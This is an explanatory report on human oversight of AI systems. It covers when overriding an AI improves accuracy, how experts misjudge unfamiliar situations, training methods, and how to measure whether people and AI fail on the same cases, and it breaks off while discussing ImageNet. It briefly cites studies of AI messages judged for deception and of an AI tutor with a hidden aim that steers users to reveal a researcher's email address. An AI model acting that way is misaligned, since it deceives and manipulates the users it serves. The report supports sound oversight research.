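When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI after an alarm improves accuracy only if the AI is then more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI is wrong in 5% of routine cases, the odds of an error are 5 to 95, so the overseer's alarm needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to justify an override. If the AI is wrong in 30% of unfamiliar cases, a ratio above 2.3 is enough. A fairly weak alarm could therefore justify an override on unfamiliar cases but reduce accuracy on routine ones. This assumes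 that both kinds of error are equally serious and that the alarm is as reliable on unfamiliar cases as on routine ones, which none of the studies above tested.

In 2009, Robert Fildes and three colleagues published an analysis of such departures in more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a computer's predictions of demand. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the companies, so Meehl's warning does not hold everywhere. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Planners probably made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the number just looked wrong to them. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

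Bail judges did worse on average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. They addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

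They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking recent events.

A blanket rule about overrides would therefore be wrong for some overseers. If an organisation records each override, the specific reason and, where possible, what happened afterwards, it can learn which overseers are spotting real broken-leg cases. The others can still send a case for a second opinion.

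## How experts go wrong when a situation is new, and what training changes

An overseer who notices that something is wrong may still misjudge what it is or what to do about it, and experience sometimes makes this more likely. For example, Kahneman and Klein describe a skyscraper fire in which the structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Steel weakens as it gets hot, and the shielding normally delays this for hours. A commander who has fought many high-rise fires has therefore learned to expect the building to stay up while the crews work, but without the shielding it may collapse before they finish.

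Something similar to what Kahneman and Klein describe happened at the World Trade Center in 2001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later concluded that the towers would probably have survived if the aircraft had not knocked so much insulation off the steel. The 9/11 Commission reported that, to its knowledge, none of the fire chiefs present thought a total collapse was possible. One senior chief worried that the upper floors might begin to collapse in a few hours. The South Tower fell 56 minutes after it was hit. The chiefs almost certainly noticed that the fire was extraordinary, but they had never had the chance to learn how such a fire would affect such a building.

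### A familiar solution can block a better one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water using three imaginary jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After five problems like this, over 80% of the volunteers kept using the same method on problems with a much shorter solution.

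Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, such as getting 25 units from jugs that hold 28, 76 and 3. The answer is 28 − 3, but 64% of the volunteers failed to find it, compared with 5% of a group that had not done the first five problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Luchins's volunteers had only a few minutes' experience, but Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested strong chess players with years of it. They showed the players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker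 players saw only this second version.

| Players | Number | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

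The experts had the knowledge to solve the problem, because they all solved it once the familiar mate was gone. With that mate available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 points on the chess rating scale. A player rated 600 points below an opponent would normally expect to score about 3%.

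This estimate is rough because it comes from such small groups and a single position. But a second experiment, with 36 different experts and four more positions, found a gap of about the same size.

The players also did not realise that the familiar solution was holding their attention. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a follow-up by the same researchers, tracked the eye movements of candidate masters. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. An overseer who sincerely reports having considered the alternatives may therefore have barely looked at them.

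Experts may also overestimate how often other experts would find the better solution. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 strong chess players both solutions to a problem and asked how many others would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 59% of candidate masters would, but none did. An organisation that asks senior staff which errors an overseer would catch could get a similarly optimistic answer.

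In most of the positions, the familiar move was still good, so missing the better one did little harm. But in one position the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the right move, compared with 75% of the strongest players. Experts can abandon a familiar move if they see that it is bad, and in a later eye-tracking experiment, all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The effect is most dangerous when the familiar answer looks adequate, as an AI's wrong answer often does.

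### Why the strongest players resisted

In the first experiment, every player saw smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The median search took between 7 and 10 seconds whether or not the players found one, so the grandmasters did not succeed by searching for longer.

In the second experiment, the strongest players saw the best move immediately about half the time, compared with 9% for candidate masters. In the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, the strongest players who missed it at first found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

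Bilalić and colleagues attribute both advantages to knowledge. The strongest players had probably met the rarer pattern more often and remembered it in finer detail, so they needed only a few seconds to retrieve it. The grandmasters could resist the familiar solution because they already knew the better one. This makes the result less encouraging for oversight of truly new problems, for which nobody has a stored solution.

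A third experiment reduced the advantage of knowing the solution. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position in which a well-known plan works, then one in which a small change makes it fail. The last position still had that change, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most players considered the plan and dismissed it. The successful players were also dissatisfied with the other options, so they went back and examined it more carefully.

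An overseer might be able to learn to look again at a rejected option. But Bilalić and colleagues think that even here the grandmasters' knowledge helped them evaluate the position and see that the other plans were poor.

### Changed rules can hurt experts more than novices

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to changes in the game's deep structure, probably because their automatic routines depended on the old structure. Changes to the game's appearance affected novices more.

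But the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. Their performance dropped more because it was better to begin with.

Experts sometimes do worse than novices. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes a study in which accountants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly. In Wiley's own experiment, people had to find a word associated with three others. When knowledge of baseball suggested a wrong answer, people who knew more about baseball did worse.

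Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies take experts outside their field. Changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is an expert. Some of the evidence is also unreliable. In one study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the level of liquid in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

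The objection is a good reason not to call experts inflexible in general. But an organisation that updates its AI still has a problem, because an overseer who knew how the old version behaved then also faces a new task. The overseer may not even be told about the change, whereas the accountants had at least read about the new rule.

### A first diagnosis can persist

Fixation means keeping a first assessment of a situation even when later evidence points against it. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) treat it as a failure to revise an assessment that may have been reasonable at first.

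In 2009, Jenny Rudolph, Bradley Morrison and John Carroll published an analysis based on 39 trainee anaesthetists who had faced a simulated emergency. During an operation, the patient became hard to ventilate. An obvious explanation was bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, but the real cause was a blockage in the breathing tube. The trainees responded in four ways:

- Some stalled and did not settle on any diagnosis.
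- Some fixated on one diagnosis and kept treating it.
- Some jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them properly, which the researchers call "diagnostic vagabonding".
- Some were adaptive. They acted on a plausible diagnosis, checked the result and moved on if it did not fit.

Rudolph and her colleagues then built a computer model to explain these patterns. In the model, a diagnosis seems more plausible as the doctor works through its treatment and uses it to interpret new signs. Alternatives take time to develop. If the first diagnosis gains plausibility too quickly, the doctor fixates on it. If alternatives come to mind too easily, the doctor abandons each diagnosis before learning whether it was right.

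Telling people to keep an open mind could therefore replace fixation with vagabonding. If the model is right, a doctor should commit to a diagnosis long enough to test it, and decide what result would count against it. But this explanation was fitted to trainees' behaviour, and the simulation does not establish that experienced anaesthetists behave the same way.

A real case suggests that experts can also keep a wrong assessment. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) describes an elderly patient who needed emergency surgery to remove a blood clot from an artery in the arm. The patient had signs of heart failure, which often means that there is too much fluid in the circulation. But very high blood sugar and a drug that increases urine output had left this patient with too little. The anaesthetist noticed and treated the low oxygen and the high blood pressure. The blood pressure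 then fell much further than intended, probably because of the missing fluid.

The patient had a heart attack around the time of the operation but survived. Other anaesthetists who reviewed the case thought the circumstances should have raised questions about the patient's fluid level. They were judging in retrospect, and Woods and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome biases how people judge others' decision-making. Still, the case illustrates how someone can respond sensibly to each abnormal sign without questioning the explanation that connects them.

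### A practised emergency can go worse when nobody announces it

Airline pilots regularly practise for emergencies in simulators, but they often know what is coming. In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events already covered in their training: an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the usual training format and in less predictable circumstances, as they might occur in flight.

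The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to events in the familiar format. When the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The same pilots faced both versions, so differences in ability between two groups cannot explain the result.

The pilots already knew all of these emergencies, and only the circumstances were new. Casner and colleagues suggest that the usual training gives pilots plenty of practice at carrying out a response but little at recognising the event and choosing a response. An overseer who performs well in a scheduled drill may lack the same practice. An entirely new failure would presumably be harder still, because there would be no rehearsed response to recall.

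### Evidence that experts can adapt

In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine experts are fast, accurate and automatic at a familiar task, but have trouble when the task changes. Hatano's standard example was a master of the abacus, who can calculate very quickly without needing to understand why the method works. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones.

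Hatano and Inagaki thought people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their task naturally varies, if they can experiment without risking a reward, and if the people around them value understanding as well as results. Many oversight jobs meet none of these conditions because the cases look alike, experimenting could be dangerous, and the organisation counts how many cases the overseer clears.

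The distinction is useful but can become circular if assessors call someone an adaptive expert only after that person has adapted. An assessor could instead ask overseers, before any test, to explain why a procedure works and when it would fail, then check whether those who answer well also do better on unfamiliar cases.

The best evidence of experts adapting comes from nuclear power plants. In 1994, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis published a study of control-room crews facing difficult simulated emergencies. The crews had detailed written procedures, but these did not fully cover the situations. One emergency was a leak of reactor coolant into a connected system, and the other was a loss of the means to remove heat from the reactor. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part in each emergency, giving 38 cases.

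Roth and colleagues found several cases where crews worked out what was happening and planned a response that went beyond the procedures. Crews that only followed the steps could not have handled those parts of the emergency. This counts against the idea that experts can only repeat what they have practised, and against having overseers follow a checklist without understanding the system.

The study mainly produced documented cases rather than a success rate for novel events, so it is less informative about how often experts succeed. The crews also had advantages that a lone overseer may lack. They worked as a team, knew how the plant was supposed to behave and could see a wide range of instruments. They also knew they were in a training simulator, where something was likely to go wrong.

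### Which step failed

These studies can appear to contradict one another partly because they tested different steps.

| People | Noticing that something was different | Explaining it | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center fire chiefs | Succeeded | Did not foresee the effect on the structure | Kept crews inside, expecting more time |
| Chess experts | Had no sign that the familiar move was inferior | Not needed | Often chose the inferior move |
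| Bridge experts and accountants | Largely given, since the rules were explicit | Largely given | Adapted less well than novices |
| Anaesthesia trainees | Succeeded | Many failed | Some kept treating the wrong cause |
| Airline pilots | Possibly slower or less certain | Possibly impaired | Responded less appropriately than in drills |
| Control-room crews | Succeeded in the documented cases | Succeeded in those cases | Went beyond the procedures |

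Most of the clear failures are in the last two columns. This supports the idea that experts notice anomalies better than they explain them, but only weakly, because most of the researchers made the problem obvious or told people about it. The chess study comes closest to testing a problem that looks normal, and the experts did badly in it.

The anaesthesia trainees knew that the patient was in trouble, so failures like theirs matter less for an overseer who only has to stop the system than for one who has to take over. The pilots' results are a reason for organisations to use unannounced drills to rehearse even a simple response, such as stopping the system.

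### Training with varied and unpredictable scenarios

If announced drills prepare people poorly for surprises, an obvious remedy is to make the drills less predictable. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 20 pilots in a simulator, using an aircraft model largely unfamiliar to them. All the pilots practised handling the same aircraft control problems, but the training was fairly predictable and uniform for ten of them and unpredictable and varied for the other ten. The pilots with the unpredictable, varied training did better when they then faced an unexpected problem that required them to apply what they had learned in a new situation.

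This is direct evidence that a benefit can carry over to an event people have not rehearsed. But the new event was still a problem in controlling an aircraft, so it does not establish that the training would help with a completely different kind of failure. The study was also small. The smallest difference that two groups of ten can reliably detect, with an 80% chance of a significant result, is roughly:

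2.8 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.25 standard deviations

That would be a very large training effect. Small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size, so an organisation should expect a smaller benefit.

Training for people who oversee an AI could include several kinds of AI error, at unpredictable times and in varied settings, mixed with many cases in which nothing is wrong. Some errors should look normal on the screen. One kind of error should appear only in the final test. If trainees improve on the errors they practised but not on that one, they have learned to handle those particular errors rather than surprises in general. This is a real risk, since planted targets in the visual search experiments mainly helped people find similar ones.

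### Comparing one's reasoning with that of experts

ShadowBox is a training method that lets people compare their thinking with that of experts who are not present. Trainees read a difficult scenario that stops at several points. At each stop, they rank options, such as possible actions or information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why.

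The comparison can show trainees a cue they overlooked or an explanation they never considered. In the data/frame account, it may give them a frame they lacked. In a 2016 evaluation, Gary Klein and Joseph Borders reported an improvement of about 28% in how closely military trainees matched the experts' rankings.

That is a substantial gain in agreement with experts, which may be nearly the same as a gain in correct decisions when the type of case is familiar. But in a novel case the experts may be wrong, and the trainees will have learned to make the same mistake. For example, a panel of fire chiefs before 2001 would probably have taught trainees that a burning skyscraper stays up. It is therefore worth choosing experts with different backgrounds and showing trainees where those experts disagree.

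### Imagining failure in advance

The premortem is a way to find weaknesses in a plan before anyone carries it out. Kahneman and Klein, who both favour it, describe these steps:

1. The team describes its plan.
2. Everyone imagines that the plan has failed and the project has been a disaster.
3. Each person takes two minutes to write down all the reasons for the failure.
4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting the reasons, starting with the leader.

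People can think of more criticisms of a plan when they treat its failure as certain. The exercise also makes it acceptable to voice doubts, which people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan. A team about to introduce an AI system could imagine that the system has made a serious error and that the overseer saw the case and let it through.

The evidence that premortems improve decisions is thin. In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an outcome as certain makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the 1989 experiment behind this claim, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct.

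In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than methods such as listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence helps an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that the team has found the plan's important flaws. Neither experiment tested whether people later handled an unforeseen event better.

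A premortem takes place before an emergency, but a similar exercise can help during one. In training developed for US Navy officers in the 1990s, Marvin Cohen and colleagues had trainees suppose that an infallible crystal ball had proved their assessment wrong, then explain how the same evidence could fit a different situation. This addresses fixation, though it takes time that an overseer may not have.

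### Bringing in someone with a fresh view

People seem particularly bad at detecting their own misdiagnoses. In 1984, David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their errors in carrying out actions, but none of their errors in identifying the state of the plant. Only someone outside the crew discovered those.

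The same thing happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed. They thought there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed.

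Klein (2006) concludes in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* that teams are not necessarily better than individuals at detecting problems. He notes that a team can watch more cues than one person and contribute different kinds of expertise, but working in a team can also make people less alert or hide early signs of trouble. A second person did not help in the case of the patient with too little fluid, where the anaesthetist made the same mistake as the physicians who had seen the patient earlier.

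The second person, like the overseer, should therefore assess the original evidence before seeing anyone else's answer. An organisation can test this arrangement by giving pairs of people unfamiliar cases with known answers, then counting how often the second person corrects the first person's wrong answer and how often they talk the first person out of a right one.

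## Measuring whether people and AI fail on the same cases

The count used to check whether a second person corrects the first also works for a person and an AI. The expected result depends on why the cases are unfamiliar, because a change that makes the AI's training useless may leave the person's knowledge still useful.

### Four kinds of novelty

A system that learns from examples is trained on pairs of inputs, *x*, and correct answers, *y*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways these pairs can change after training, known as covariate, label and concept shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds semantic shift, in which classes appear that were absent from training.

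| What changes | Civilian example | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| The appearance of inputs (covariate shift): p(x) changes, but p(y given x) does not | A vision system trained on daytime images has to work at night | A system that learned to find tanks in desert photographs searches a snowy forest |
| The frequency of outcomes (label shift): p(y) changes, but p(x given y) does not | An outbreak raises the share of infants on a ward with an infection from 1% to 10% | An enemy mines a road where nearly every buried object used to be scrap metal |
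| The relation between cues and outcomes (concept shift): p(y given x) changes | Vaccination lowers the risk of death for COVID-19 patients | An enemy starts moving ammunition in delivery vans, which used to be harmless |
| The kinds of case that exist (semantic shift): a new y appears | Patients arrive with pneumonia caused by a new virus | An underwater drone attacks a harbour for the first time |

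The night-time example comes from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and the two COVID-19 examples come from *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*. The other examples are invented. The labels vary between sources, and the medical imaging paper classifies a new disease as concept shift.

People have the clearest advantage when only the appearance of inputs changes. A soldier who has seen vehicles in every season can probably recognise a tank in snow, so the soldier and the AI are not especially likely to fail together. But Hodge and colleagues also list fog and blurred cameras among the causes of covariate shift, and a person watching the same video feed can fail in those cases too, though someone who can look out of the window has a better chance.

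When an outcome becomes more or less common, whether a person makes the same mistakes as an AI depends on whether someone has told them about the change. Suppose a sign of infection has a likelihood ratio of 20. On a ward where 1% of infants are infected, an infant with the sign has a 17% chance of infection. During an outbreak that infects 10% of infants, the chance is 69%. An AI that nobody has updated will still give 17%. A nurse who has heard about the outbreak can adjust, but one who hasn't will probably make the same mistake as the AI.

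Experience helps least when the relation between cues and outcomes changes, because the person and the AI have both learned the old relation. A model trained on patients treated before a vaccine was introduced would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards, and so might a doctor who relied only on memories of those patients. Knowing what the vaccine does can prevent this error by giving the doctor a reason to distrust the old pattern. The person and the AI are likely to fail on the same cases unless the person understands why the old pattern held and learns that the reason no longer applies.

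People and AI systems will probably both fail to diagnose a new kind of case. A person may still notice that it doesn't match anything they know, but a system with a fixed list of possible answers has to choose one unless its designers gave it a way to reject a case. If the new case looks ordinary, both will probably fail to notice that it is new.

In practice, several kinds of change often occur together. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that hospitals had to switch off during the pandemic because it could not adapt to a changing mix of patients. These patients' records may have looked different from those of earlier patients, and sepsis may have been more or less common among them.

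### The four-way table

These expectations are only hypotheses. To test them, an assessor gives the person and the AI the same cases, scores each answer as right or wrong, and works out what share of the cases falls into each cell:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | a | b |
| **Person wrong** | c | d |

The four shares add up to 1. The person's accuracy is a + b, the AI's is a + c, and d is the share of cases that are shared failures. Several measures come from this table:

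- **Human accuracy on the AI's errors** = b / (b + d). This is the share of the AI's errors that the person, working alone, gets right.
- **Excess shared failure** = d − (c + d)(b + d). The second term is the share of cases that both would get wrong if their errors were unrelated. The result is the covariance of the two sets of errors.
- **Correlation of errors** = excess shared failure / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.
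- **Error consistency**, or kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Observed agreement is a + d, since the two "agree" when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is (a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d), which is how often this would happen by chance.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether people and image-recognition systems work in similar ways. The measure corrects for chance because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of cases, however differently they work. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is closely related to the correlation between the two observers' errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that kappa equals twice the covariance of those errors divided by (1 − expected agreement).

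A low kappa can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of cases and a person on 70%, and the person fails on every case the AI gets wrong. The person would catch none of the AI's errors, but kappa would be only 0.22. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain that kappa cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different. When the accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of answers that one side would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

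The most useful figure for an overseer is therefore human accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Kappa helps show whether low accuracy on those cases comes from errors that overlap with the AI's or from a person who is often wrong in general.

### A worked example

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected the largest known set of such comparisons on tasks that resemble AI oversight. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, for example, and others whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three paid raters answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the answer of a human committee. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. The committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%. The rest of the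 table follows by subtraction:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were right on 36.7% of the items the AI got wrong (12.7 / 34.7, calculated from unrounded figures). People and the AI both failed on 22.0% of all items. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have failed on 13.0% (37.5% × 34.7%). If people had failed on every item the AI got wrong, both would have failed on 34.7%. Observed agreement was 71.8% and agreement expected by chance was 53.8%, so kappa was (0.718 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538), or 0.39.

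People were wrong on 63% of the items the AI got wrong and on 24% of those it got right, so their failures overlapped much more than chance would predict, but far from completely. For these items, the weaker version of the claim about shared failure is true, but the literal version, that people nearly always fail when the AI does, is false.

The overlap varied between tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for their test items:

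| Task | People right | AI right | AI's errors that people got right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 46% | 0.55 |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 36% | 0.18 |

People caught the largest share of the AI's errors on the robot task, even though it had the highest kappa of the three, because they were good at the task overall. An assessor who assigned overseers to the task with the lowest kappa would have missed the one where they caught the largest share of errors.

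A second AI, Gemini 3 Flash, was less useful than people as a check on Sonnet. Its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Sonnet's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model.

Using these corrections is harder. An organisation that always took the people's answer would fix the 12.7% of items that only the AI got wrong but introduce errors on the 15.5% that only the people got wrong. Always choosing correctly between the two would give an accuracy of 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to approach this with rules that chose an answer based on how confident the people and the AI each were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points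 less accurate than always using the better of the two.

### How far the result applies

The study has several limits as evidence about expert overseers facing unfamiliar cases:

- The raters were paid online workers, and they voted in groups. A specialist might catch more of the AI's errors, and a single rater would probably catch fewer.
- The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that there would be errors to study. The AI's error rate therefore does not indicate how often it would fail in normal use.
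- Nobody deliberately changed the conditions to take the AI outside its training data. The items were hard, but the study did not separate the four kinds of novelty.
- The answer keys only had to be at least 90% accurate. If a key is wrong and both sides give the true answer, the item counts as a shared failure, which makes the overlap look larger than it is.
- People mostly judged the same text as the AI. The lens model suggests that an overseer with separate information, such as a nurse who can see the patient, could do better.

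Overlap may matter more on off-distribution cases, where the AI's accuracy is often unknown. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who makes a forecast and can adjust it using an AI's forecast. If the person knows how accurate the AI is, they can benefit whenever its forecast contains any useful information that theirs lacks. If they know only that the AI is at least somewhat informative, they can still be sure of benefiting on average when the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. When the errors tend to go the same way, a guaranteed benefit requires:

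γ < δ × N

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. N is small for a skilled person, so even a modest overlap in errors can remove the guarantee. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors went in the same direction in real forecasting data. Prompts, such as one asking the model to focus on factors others might have missed, reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

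### What happened when people saw the AI's suggestions

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways for an AI to help the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with brief reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Each method is compared with people working alone on the items that the same model got wrong.

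| | Right on the AI's errors, alone | Right on the AI's errors, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, moving from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and to 64.5% with the second. People did 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points better on the items the AI got right, which hid most of the loss. With the first method, kappa rose from 0.39 to about 0.61. An organisation that tracked only its overseers' overall accuracy would not have noticed that they had stopped catching almost half the errors they used to catch.

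Showing raters a correct alternative did not help much. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. They may have found the wrong answer persuasive for the same reasons Sonnet did.

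The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and could not establish that raters had been randomly assigned, so differences between the raters may explain part of the fall. Still, the fall was similar for two methods and two models, and it fits earlier research on automation bias.

### A study with fewer useful corrections

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that people had less to contribute. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared online raters with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

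This does not mean that the errors overlapped much more. The main difference is that people were worse at these tasks. On the test items, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. If the 8.9% applies to the same items, people were right on 8.9 / 31.1, or about 29%, of the AI's errors. If the errors were unrelated, people would have been right on 49.9% of the AI's errors. The 29% is a little under three-fifths of that, and the same is true in Shi and colleagues' study (36.7% against 62.5%). The estimate is rough because Xu and colleagues do not make clear which items the 8.9% refers to. Raters could also use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some "human" errors may have come from another AI.

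The most useful part of the study for an assessor may be its description of which cases people and the AI each missed. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people caught social manipulation, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In records of AI agents at work, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI noticed wrong amounts in routine transactions. These patterns come from small numbers of cases, but they suggest that an overseer could concentrate on the kinds of error that people are better at catching.

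On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation that asked people to review only the cases where the AI's confidence was low would have missed many mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

### Running the test in one's own setting

An organisation can measure shared failure with its own overseers and its own system:

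1. **Choose cases with answers that someone can establish independently.** Neither the overseer's verdict nor the AI's should help to determine the correct answer.
2. **Sort the cases by what has changed.** Include familiar cases and as many of the four kinds of novelty as possible, and record separately whether each case is new to the overseer. Mix in plenty of cases that the AI gets right, since people behave differently when errors are common.
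3. **Give each side the information it would have at work.** Geirhos and colleagues required identical inputs because they wanted to compare ways of processing an image. An overseer who can normally examine the patient or telephone a colleague should be able to do so in the test, within the usual time limit.
4. **Collect the person's answer before showing the AI's.** The person should also record how confident they are and whether anything seems odd. Lock these answers so that nobody can revise them later.
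5. **Show the AI's answer and collect a final one.** Count how often the person abandons a correct answer and how often they correct a wrong one. If overseers normally see the AI's answer first, randomly assign some cases to that arrangement too, because committing to an answer beforehand may make people more independent than they are at work.
6. **Fill in a four-way table for each kind of novelty.** Pooling easy and hard tasks can create a correlation between errors even if there is none within either task. Report human accuracy on the AI's errors first, then kappa.
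7. **Examine every shared failure.** Find out whether the answer key was wrong, whether both sides lacked the same information, or whether both relied on the same misleading cue. Only the last two are problems with oversight, and they need different remedies.

When measuring what share of an AI's errors people catch, the number of errors matters more than the number of cases. If people catch about 37% of the errors, an assessor needs roughly 90 errors to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. That takes 300 cases if the AI is wrong on 30% of them, but 1,800 if it is wrong on 5%. Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. In simulations by Klein, Meven and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases.

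Mistakes in handling the data can reverse the result. Shi and colleagues found that on one dataset, leftover answers from an earlier phase had given the unassisted committees about seven members instead of three, which made unassisted people look better than they were. On another dataset, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from one of the assisted groups. An assessor should check that every condition has the same number of people per case and count the discarded answers separately for each condition.

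## What comparisons of people and AI on unfamiliar cases show

Few published studies report enough to fill in a four-way table, because most give only the overall accuracy of the people and of the AI. The studies also differ in whether the cases were unfamiliar to the people, the AI, or both. A new virus is unfamiliar to both, but a grainy photograph of a car may be unfamiliar only to the AI, because people have seen thousands of cars.

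### Photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train and test image-recognition systems. In 2019, researchers collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the systems were less accurate on them. In a study published in 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested whether people would also be less accurate on the new photographs. Five people trained for the task and then classified photographs from both sets.

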